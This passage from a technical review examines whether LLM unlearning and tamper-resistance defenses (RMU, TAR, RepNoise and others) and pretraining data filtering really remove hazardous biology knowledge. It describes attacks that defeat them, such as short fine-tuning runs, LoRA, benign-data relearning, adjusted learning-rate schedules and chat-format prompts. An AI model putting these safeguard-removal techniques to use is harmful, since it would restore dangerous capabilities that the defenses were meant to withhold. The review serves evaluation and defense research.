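The methods that damaged general knowledge most also allowed the most recovery after retraining. Models treated with the last two methods stayed near chance and lost almost nothing on MMLU, so unlearning methods no longer all fail this test.

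But passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Deeb and Roger warn that a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, in which case retraining on T would not expose V even though the model still contained it. MCU comes close to this description. Xiao and colleagues designed it to act on features specific to individual examples because training on related examples cannot restore them. One would expect a score of 26.4% whether MCU had removed the facts or hidden them one at a time. V also held only about 29 biology questions, so each question was worth more than three percentage points. In addition, Xiao and colleagues chose one of MCU's settings by looking at accuracy after the attack.

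They also designed an attack specifically against their method. The attack trained the model's activations to resemble those of the original model. MCU was again the most resistant, but this attack also used only the facts in T, so the result does not rule out separate hiding.

### Relearning from harmless public text

Deeb and Roger's attacker has most of the forget set, but a real attacker may have none of it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether text that anyone can find would be enough to recover the knowledge. They fine-tuned treated versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B on general background material related to 15 WMDP questions. GPT-4 wrote the material with the help of public articles, and a filter removed passages that answered an evaluation question.

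They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 rate the written replies from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr averaged 5.92. Unlearning by training a small set of added weights lowered the average to 1.67 with gradient ascent and to 1 with NPO. Fine-tuning on the harmless text then raised these averages to 5.2 and 5.08.

A model treated with gradient ascent scored 24.7% on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning it on related text raised the score to 47.8% when the text was in English and 43.8% when it was in German, but the model scored only 25.1% after fine-tuning on gibberish. The recovery therefore depended on the text used for fine-tuning.

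Hu and colleagues explain the effect with a small artificial example. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred repeatedly, then unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". The model became more likely to continue with "Mark", even though the new data never contained "Mark". Unlearning had made each name less probable but had not broken the link between them. Recovery depended on the strength of this link. After 17 relearning steps, the model produced the pair in every test if each original list had contained it seven times, and in no test if each had contained it once.

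With RMU, by contrast, relearning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1% (the original model scored 51.8%) but raised the rating of written answers only from 1.89 to 2.24. Many replies just repeated one token. An attack that used knowledge of which layer RMU had corrupted raised the rating to 4.84.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge more effectively when the data resembles the target questions in sentence form than when it covers the same topic. The tests used TOFU and tried to recover the full names of authors that a model had unlearned. One set of fine-tuning data contained other facts about the same authors. A second set asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same wording as the target questions. The second set consistently restored more. In one setting with gradient ascent,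 the topical set restored nothing even after many steps, while the similarly worded set restored names after a few. A developer who checks only whether fine-tuning on related topics revives dangerous knowledge could therefore miss the data most likely to revive it.

### Tampering attacks as a stress test

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared many more methods and attacks than these experiments did. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight checkpoints for each. With one public model added, this gave 65 models. They ran eleven attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt, and six were tampering attacks, which change the model's activations or weights.

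The table gives the WMDP biology accuracy, in percent, of the best checkpoint for each of four methods. The last column gives the MT-Bench score out of 10.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
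| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting, which redirects the model's internal processing of hazardous text, had the best balance of low WMDP scores and preserved abilities. It looked almost perfect when tested with prompts, but fine-tuning brought its score back to within four points of the original. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR resisted the attacks, but its MT-Bench score shows the model could barely hold a conversation.

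Che and colleagues argue that a company should run tampering attacks, such as fine-tuning, even if it never releases its weights, because the best prompt attack in a test gives only a lower limit on what prompts can recover. If fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much as the best prompts, its result can serve as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might recover.

To test this, they compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning matched or beat the prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private attack whose details most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a conservative estimate of what prompts can elicit, but not a guaranteed upper limit, since the private attack, the closest test of an unforeseen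 attack, beat it on five models. The evidence also comes from variants of a single base model. It is reassuring when a hosted model resists tampering, but a failure shows only that someone with the weights could recover the capability, and doesn't prove that some prompt would bring it out.

### Does the test teach the answers?

All these studies treat recovery as a sign that the knowledge was still there. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that a test may itself put the information into the model. Their main experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, which therefore could not have learned anything about TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors and tested it on other questions about them. Its accuracy rose significantly.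 The model had nothing to recover, so the training questions must have contained patterns that helped it choose the right option.

This is a serious problem for tests built on TOFU, although the experiment also has a weakness. The question set has ten questions on each author. Unless the split kept each author's questions together, some of the gain may have come from learning about the same people.

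Feng and colleagues extend the objection to prompts. Łucki and colleagues had found a 100-token prefix that raised an RMU model's accuracy to about 54% on WMDP biology. Recording a choice among four options takes two bits, so the right answers to 55% of 1,300 questions would take about 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so the prefix could in principle have contained the answers.

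This shows only that the prefix had room for the answers. Łucki and colleagues optimized it on six questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to more than a thousand others could have got into it. Feng and colleagues also optimized a prefix on a small model that had memorized the test. The same prefix raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of that model from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they read as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. But the prefix may also have helped the model use what it already knew, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

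Their evidence on answer formats is stronger. Accuracy returned to nearly the original level when they scored fine-tuned models by the most probable letter, but much of the recovery disappeared, especially for NPO, when they scored the same kind of models by the probability of each answer's text. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods and found the opposite error, that multiple-choice accuracy often overstated how well unlearning had worked.

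Feng and colleagues propose two principles. The first, "minimal information injection", is that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible, and evaluators should state a limit on how much they add. The second, "downstream task awareness", is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including written answers.

The first principle suits a claim that information is absent from the weights better than it suits a claim of tamper resistance. Tamper resistance depends on how fast an attacker can train the model, regardless of what information the weights contained before. Readers therefore have to judge each of the studies above by the claim it is meant to refute.

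Deeb and Roger answered the objection in their birthday experiments by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2%, only slightly above guessing, so the rise from 35% to 83% in the model with deliberately hidden birthdays must have come mostly from knowledge already in the weights. The objection also doesn't explain the high recovery after RMU on the same dataset.

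They had no such control for the three datasets of pretraining knowledge, because Llama had already learned those facts. The birthday control doesn't fully cover this gap, because questions written by people may contain clues to the right option, such as the length or style of the answers, and random years contain none. If retraining on some WMDP questions were enough to teach a model the others, the models treated with CIR should also have improved, but in Xiao and colleagues' results they gained only a few points in biology. This evidence is indirect, because the test sets and training lengths differed and CIR might have made the models slower to learn, but it makes teaching an unlikely explanation for a recovery of 88%.

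Hu and colleagues' experiments give clearer evidence of hidden knowledge on some datasets than on others. They fine-tuned a version of Phi-1.5 that had never seen TOFU on the same relearning text, and it produced none of the missing book titles. The unlearned model produced 40% of them after 30 steps. Controls for the artificial name lists and for passages from *Harry Potter* also showed no gain, so in these cases the text revived knowledge the model still had. The WMDP experiment has no comparable control. The researchers filtered direct answers out of the relearning text, but general biology can still help a model work out specific answers. The experiment shows that harmless text restores the ability to answer, but not how much of that ability had remained in the weights.

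Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers from the WMDP forget and retain sets, and they too had no comparison model that had never seen the material. That comparison isn't needed to test tamper resistance, and their results refute claims of tamper resistance for every method that left the model usable. The single-step attacks are their most persuasive evidence that the models retained the knowledge, since one update on at most 64 passages is unlikely to teach enough biology to gain 25 points. But Che and colleagues measured recovery only with multiple-choice questions. The RMU model's written answers in Hu's experiment show that a model can regain most of its score on such questions and still be of little use to an attacker.

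## Independent re-tests of models claimed to resist tampering

Many of the unlearning methods that failed these retraining tests had never been claimed to survive fine-tuning. Li and colleagues, for instance, excluded fine-tuning from RMU's threat model. In 2024, two research groups did make that claim about their methods for open-weight models, RepNoise and TAR. Both groups released their models and code, so other researchers could repeat the attacks that the defenses had reportedly withstood.

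### RepNoise

In *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) presented RepNoise as the first effective defense of its kind for models whose weights the developer no longer controls. Their attacker starts with a model that refuses harmful requests and fine-tunes it on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The attack succeeds if the model's harmfulness score passes a threshold set by the defender. The defense works if reaching that threshold takes more training than the attacker can carry out.

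The method minimizes a sum of three terms:

L = L_retain − α · L_forget + β · L_noise

L_retain and L_forget are the model's prediction errors on harmless and harmful text, respectively. Training keeps the first low and raises the second. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, and α and β set the balance among these terms. RMU scrambles the activations at one early layer, whereas RepNoise targets every layer, because Rosati and colleagues believed that shallower defenses leave the harmful information intact. When they froze the earliest layers during training, the defense failed completely.

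Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat and attacked it by fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training update). A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The attacks raised the original model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, but the defended model's only to between 0.08 and 0.13. The defense lowered the model's MMLU score by just one point. Rosati and colleagues wrote that the method works by "removing information about harmful representations". But the experiment measured the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge, because the questions covered subjects such as animal abuse and violent crime and the classifier judged only whether an answer was harmful.

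The paper also reported that higher learning rates and more data could defeat the defense, as could harmful questions from a different dataset. An attacker could use any of these.

### TAR

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) focused mainly on dangerous knowledge, which they measured with WMDP. They assumed an attacker who has unrestricted access to the weights and can fine-tune for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, but who can't use a large fraction of the compute that went into the original training, since someone with that much compute could train a model without safeguards anyway.

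TAR has two stages. The first resembles RMU and pushes the activations for hazardous text toward random vectors. The second rehearses the attack. The training program fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, checks how well this worked, and then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would work less well. It repeats this 750 times while minimizing

λ_TR · mean of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

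Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is lowest when the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about the next word of a hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, but this hindered the attacker only in the first few steps. Maximizing uncertainty hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

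"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama 3 8B Instruct against 28 "adversaries", each a fine-tuning attack with particular settings. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 31.3% on WMDP biology, compared with 57.7% for RMU and 70.5% for the untreated model. According to the abstract, attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Later, the paper acknowledged that TAR did not withstand parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The usual form, LoRA, is common because it needs less memory and compute than full fine-tuning.

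Tamirisa and colleagues also ran one of the first outside tests of RepNoise. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time against the RepNoise model and 72.5% of the time against an ordinary refusal-trained model. The comparison is loose because the two were built on different base models, but RepNoise showed no sign of a benefit.

### Repeating the original attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested RepNoise and TAR using the released models. They chose these defenses because both papers had defined their threat models clearly, and they used only attacks that those threat models allowed. They also asked the teams that developed the defenses to confirm that their own implementations of the methods were correct.

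Qi and colleagues first reran the original attacks with the original code. The RepNoise code presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order every time, so the results never varied. The team then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

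The TAR results were similar. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two 1,000-step attacks failed completely and that a third raised the WMDP biology score to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs scored above 60% for each of the three attacks.

A developer cannot control how an attacker shuffles the data, and an attacker whose first run fails can try again. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hypothetical attack that works 30% of the time, an attacker who tries five times will succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A single test would probably show the defense holding, even though it would be of little use against repeated attempts.

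Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the custom attack code with a standard trainer from Hugging Face. The attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise no longer gave any protection. Faults in the original code may partly explain the change. That code trained the model to predict the questions and the filler that pads short examples to equal length, as well as the harmful answers, which probably weakened the attack. In addition, 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used for the defense and the attack. Qi and colleagues kept the same data in their main experiments to keep their results comparable.

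The researchers also examined why some attacks on TAR failed. The model's error jumped in the first few steps of these attacks, and the researchers suspected that the resulting large updates damaged the model. When they changed how the learning rate varied over the attack, the jump largely disappeared, and the attack consistently restored most of the WMDP score with about the same amount of computing. At least some of TAR's resistance therefore seems to have come from unstable training, which an attacker can avoid.

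### Recovery without dangerous data

Qi and colleagues recovered much of the seemingly missing knowledge from the first released version of TAR without fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% with the standard WMDP prompt, but above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format. In that format it answered in ordinary text, so GPT-4o and human readers each identified which options it had chosen, and the score was above 45% by either method. With the usual scoring by letter, adding a single start-of-text marker raised the score from 24.0% to 39.8%. This version of TAR therefore did not meet the second of the five claims, resistance to changes in wording and format, even before anyone had tampered with it.

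Like Łucki and colleagues, Qi and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning on unrelated data would bring the missing ability back. They fine-tuned a model treated with RepNoise separately on two sets of 100 harmless examples, one that gave the model a new, obedient persona and another from earlier research on harmless data that happens to weaken safeguards. Each set restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions, so the treatment had not removed it.

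The corresponding result for TAR is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning for 1,000 steps on the retain set restored most of the WMDP biology score. But the retain set contained more than 42,000 biology-related passages, which Tamirisa and colleagues had separated from the forget set using another language model's labels, so it may still have included some useful material. The attack also took nearly three times as much computing as a similar one on the forget set, and the experiment included no comparison with a model that had never known the answers. The result is strong evidence against tamper resistance, since the attacker needed no dangerous data, but weaker evidence that all the recovered knowledge was already in the weights.

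### Damage to other abilities

Tamirisa and colleagues had mainly used MMLU to measure how much TAR reduced the model's general performance. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests, and the table gives some of their results in percent. In the last two rows, higher figures mean that the model complied with more harmful requests.

| Test | Untreated model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
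|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

TAR lowered the model's MMLU score by about ten points. On tests that require written answers, the model often produced nonsense. It also complied more often with harmful requests outside the removed topics, possibly because TAR overwrote part of the earlier refusal training.

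The second version no longer did better when the questions were in chat format, but it had become worse at ordinary biology. It often gave garbled answers to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?", whereas the first version had answered them fairly fluently.

The drop in the model's performance also depended on the prompt. The second version scored 5.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench when the prompt included the start-of-text marker and 2.3 when it did not. Prompt differences may partly explain why Che and colleagues measured an even lower score for a TAR model, though they tested a different model.

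### How the defenses' developers responded

In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the main problems and explained two of them. First, one of the datasets meant to preserve the model's normal abilities had contained a lot of material from the forget set. After they cleaned it and trained new models, the weakness to chat prompts disappeared. Second, a fault in a software library had overridden their random seeds, which determine how the data is shuffled, so every data order in the test attacks had also occurred in TAR's training.

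With that fault corrected, they also found that results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run. At 500 steps, the defense still held against nearly all their attacks. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. It reports an average post-attack score of 35.2% on biology across 26 adversaries of 500 steps each.

This is still an improvement on the 61.6% average after the same kind of attack without the rehearsal stage, and TAR had rehearsed only 64-step attacks. But Tamirisa and colleagues disclosed that when an attack on TAR fails, the attacked model usually does badly on harmless subjects too. They argue that this is the attacker's problem, but it is also a problem for an honest user whose fine-tuning data happens to include some hazardous text.

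The RepNoise group did not publish a comparable point-by-point reply. In their revised paper, they thank Qi and Wei for discussions and feedback. They changed the title to *Representation Noising: A Defence Mechanism Against Harmful Finetuning*, dropping the claim that the method "effectively prevents" such attacks, and added that RepNoise should not yet "be considered as a comprehensive defence".

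Qi and colleagues accept that both methods may still make attacks harder in some cases, but they object to claims that are broader than the tests behind them. They cite burglary ratings for safes as a model for narrower claims. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

The comparison with safes is limited because a burglar has to open each safe separately, while someone who strips the safeguard from an open-weight model can share the altered copy. Only one person has to carry out the attack, and only once. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise describe tamper resistance as raising the initial effort an attack takes, and say that attackers can eventually get around it.

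### The average and the worst case

TAR's original headline figure of 31.3% was an average over all 28 adversaries. Qi and colleagues pointed out that 20 of them were variants of one attack, fine-tuning on the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two of the 28 used LoRA fine-tuning, the kind of attack that both groups had found to break TAR.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model with a WMDP score of 28% and two attacks raise it to 65%. The average is

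(26 × 28 + 2 × 65) / 28 = 858 / 28 ≈ 31%

A reader who sees only the average would conclude that the model stays close to the 25% guessing level, even though an attacker using one of the two successful attacks gets 65%.

The evaluator could also lower the average without improving the defense. Adding 20 more variants of the unsuccessful attack would bring it down to 29.5%. Treating the 26 failures as one class of attack and the two successes as another, with equal weight for each class, would instead raise the average to 46.5%, but the worst case would be 65% under either method.

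The revised TAR paper runs each attack three times with different seeds, which is better than running it once, but it averages the results. In their checklist for evaluators, Qi and colleagues ask for the worst result instead.

The average result across attacks is worth reporting alongside the worst case because it gives some idea of how long an attacker would have to search. The worst case depends on how hard the evaluators looked, so a defense tested against five attacks will tend to have a better worst case than an equally strong one tested against fifty.

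### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other groups had released with added defenses, including TAR. The researchers used nine attacks. Most were forms of harmful fine-tuning, two used harmless data, and one altered the model's internal signals while it was running. To compare models fairly, the researchers used a search program to try 40 combinations of settings for every pair of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all.

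They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores replies from 0 to 1 on how far they comply with a harmful request and how specific and convincing they are. For each pair, they kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its starting value. Without this limit, the search could produce a high harmfulness score while badly damaging the model's general abilities. In one case, Qwen3-8B complied more but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would have been little practical help to an attacker.

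The worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for every model. TAR had the largest reported improvement of the five defended versions, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But TAR had also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing replies, so some of the improvement may reflect a less capable model.

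Hossain and colleagues also trained defended models themselves, applying seven methods to three base models each. None of the methods withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. A defense called Booster did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. When they tuned its settings for this attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. The same search for strong LoRA attacks still raised the score to at least 0.82 for every tuned defense they tried. A developer could accurately claim that Booster helps against light contamination of a customer's fine-tuning data. That would be useful to a company that hosts models, but not to one that releases weights to determined attackers.

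In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no harder to tamper with. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning with 64 examples brought Llama 3 70B Instruct to 0.93 and the 8B version to 0.83.

TamperBench provides limited evidence about removal claims because Hossain and colleagues used it to test whether models keep refusing, and explicitly excluded defenses that rely on the model's ignorance. An attacker could strip the refusals from a model that had never learned any virology and get confident but wrong answers. StrongREJECT does not directly check whether answers are correct, so such a model could score badly on the benchmark even though it lacked the dangerous knowledge. To test a removal claim, an evaluator would have to combine the same kind of search with a test of knowledge.

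### Thousands of steps or several hundred

The TAR team lowered its claim from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds, which fits a wider pattern. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2025), a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that even the best defenses withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

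One reason independent re-tests find weaknesses that developers' own tests miss may be the way researchers develop defenses. Tamirisa and colleagues added some attacks to their test after those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. They also trained TAR against a shortened version of one of them, a two-stage attack, and the average WMDP score after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This is a sensible way to improve a defense, but it means that the final test includes attacks the developers have already worked to stop. An outsider is more likely to try an attack they haven't prepared for.

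The figure from outside re-tests could be somewhat too pessimistic, because researchers who fail to break a defense may be less likely to publish than those who succeed. This bias can't explain the TAR case, though, because TAR's developers reproduced the problem themselves.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because the amount of data per step varies. In the re-test, the larger RepNoise attack used 10,000 examples in batches of four, or 2,500 steps. A typical TAR attack had only 1,000 steps, but with batches of 64 it processed 64,000 passages, counting repeats. Qi and colleagues estimated that the TAR attack needed about ten times as much computing. A claim of resistance needs to include the batch size and total computing as well as the number of steps.

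*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites the argument that current tests may overestimate how durable defenses are. It suggests that defenses applied before release may share a limit when an attacker adapts to them. Some defense researchers have reported such failures in their own work. Stephen Casper helped develop LAT, a method that trains a model while disturbing its internal signals, and co-authored TamperBench. Only two of the five released defenses in that benchmark showed even a partial improvement, and LAT was not one of them.

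## Models trained with and without the dangerous data

The defenses in those re-tests all started from a fully trained model whose training data included the dangerous text. Evaluators had no matching model trained without that text, so they could not tell how much of a recovered score came from the fine-tuning itself.

To measure the effect of data filtering, researchers train two models from scratch with the same architecture, settings and amount of text, but leave the dangerous documents out of one training set. The difference between the two models' scores shows what those documents contributed. The unfiltered model also provides a baseline for attacks that try to restore the capability, since the filtered model has fully recovered once it scores as well as the unfiltered one.

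The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned it on such genomes in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, fine-tuning on sequences from 110 harmful human-infecting viruses restored part of the worrying ability. But Evo 2 has no twin trained with the excluded genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. The fine-tuning could have restored a tenth of the lost ability or nearly all of it.

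Training both models costs roughly twice as much as training one, which is one reason the experiments below use small models. The comparison also depends on how good the filter is, because any dangerous documents it misses go into both models.

### Taking biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues presented *Deep Ignorance* at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. They used a language model to draw up their filter's list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. A small classifier then checked only the 8% or so of training documents that contained enough of these terms, using 0.83% as much computing as the training itself. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour.

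Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total. One version of the filter used no classifier and removed every document that the key terms flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training set.

While preparing their tests, the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a model could score far above the 25% guessing level without knowing any biology. They therefore discarded the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options side by side.

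The filtered models scored at chance on this second test. On multiple choice they did significantly worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, the defense that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, lowered the score further. Filtering caused no noticeable loss in general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense. But the unfiltered model had only modest knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when it passed 50% on the original WMDP biology test.

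Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a similar experiment with a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models. They reported that filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions "by 33% relative", with no significant loss on the harmless tests. The accuracy itself fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The percentage refers to the margin above guessing:

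(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

This is a reasonable way to measure the effect, but a reader who sees only the 33% might imagine a much larger drop. The unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that margin.

The same experiment shows why a classifier's accuracy can't replace a test of the trained model. Chen and colleagues tried six classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best one took too much compute to run on everything, so they used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained with this two-step filter scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained with no filter. The filter probably failed because real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer who reports only that a filter was 96% accurate on a labeled sample has therefore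 not shown that it removed anything that affects the model's dangerous capabilities.

### Attacking the filtered models

Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did, using the WMDP biology forget set, the same documents from which they had taken their key terms. They trained on it for two passes, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models' scores rose but remained well below the unfiltered model's. The attack was fairly severe for its size because the documents closely matched the test.

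Fine-tuning on harmless text gave clearer evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, models protected by circuit breaking quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles contained little about the subject, so the circuit-breaking models must have kept the knowledge in their weights, and the filtered models apparently had no comparable knowledge to recover.

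Two other results suggest that multiple-choice scores can rise without a gain in knowledge. An attack on the filtered models' internal activations raised their scores on multiple choice but not on the test with separate answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at guessing. They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data, expecting this to make the models harder to retrain than filtering alone would. Instead, the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. Part of an apparent recovery may therefore be skill at the test, a concern similar to Feng and colleagues' objection to retraining tests.

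O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use dangerous information that someone else supplied. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, so they could still read and reason about biology even though they lacked the facts. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the answer in the prompt, unless an attacker also fine-tuned them.

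Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behavior. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's group suggests that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive from almost any text.

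### Finer filters and larger models

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole document. An article about greenhouses might contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a model can learn from such fragments. The language model GPT-2, for example, learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used a classifier to mark tokens related to the unwanted subject, then either did not train the model to predict those tokens or replaced them with a blank marker.

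They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the model trained with blanked-out tokens was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size, and the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

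The factor of 7,000 describes the models before an attack and is little guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filter. Rathi and Radford measured that by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched its unfiltered counterpart. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one treated with RMU, while the model with filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering over the defenses they compared it with, although the two experiments differed in subject, model size and measure of recovery. Data filtering is therefore not always "more than ten times as resistant" as other defenses.

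Maiwald and colleagues tested whether the effect of size holds outside ordinary language, in protein language models. These models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and researchers use them to predict how mutations will affect a protein. The team trained versions of one such model, ESM-2, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the sequences. A narrower filter removed only the viral proteins, or 0.9%.

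Filtering reduced viral ability more in larger models than in smaller ones. One test compared the models' ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. As the unfiltered model grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, its score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. With the narrower filter, the score rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

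But the filter's effect varied widely between virus families. At 3 billion weights, it lowered the mutation score by an average of 0.124 across all viral tests. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and 0.018 for the influenza family. Retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any loss. A developer who announced that a filter had reduced "performance on viral proteins" would be correct on average but would mislead readers about influenza.

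These trends cover only models of up to 3 billion weights, and the protein study trained just one model per setting. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering keeps a model from learning a subject during training but doesn't make the subject harder to learn later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to add that resistance during the original training, again using medicine as the subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on the most medical quarter of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting those documents.

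The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion weights. The middle column gives the number of tokens of medical papers that each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
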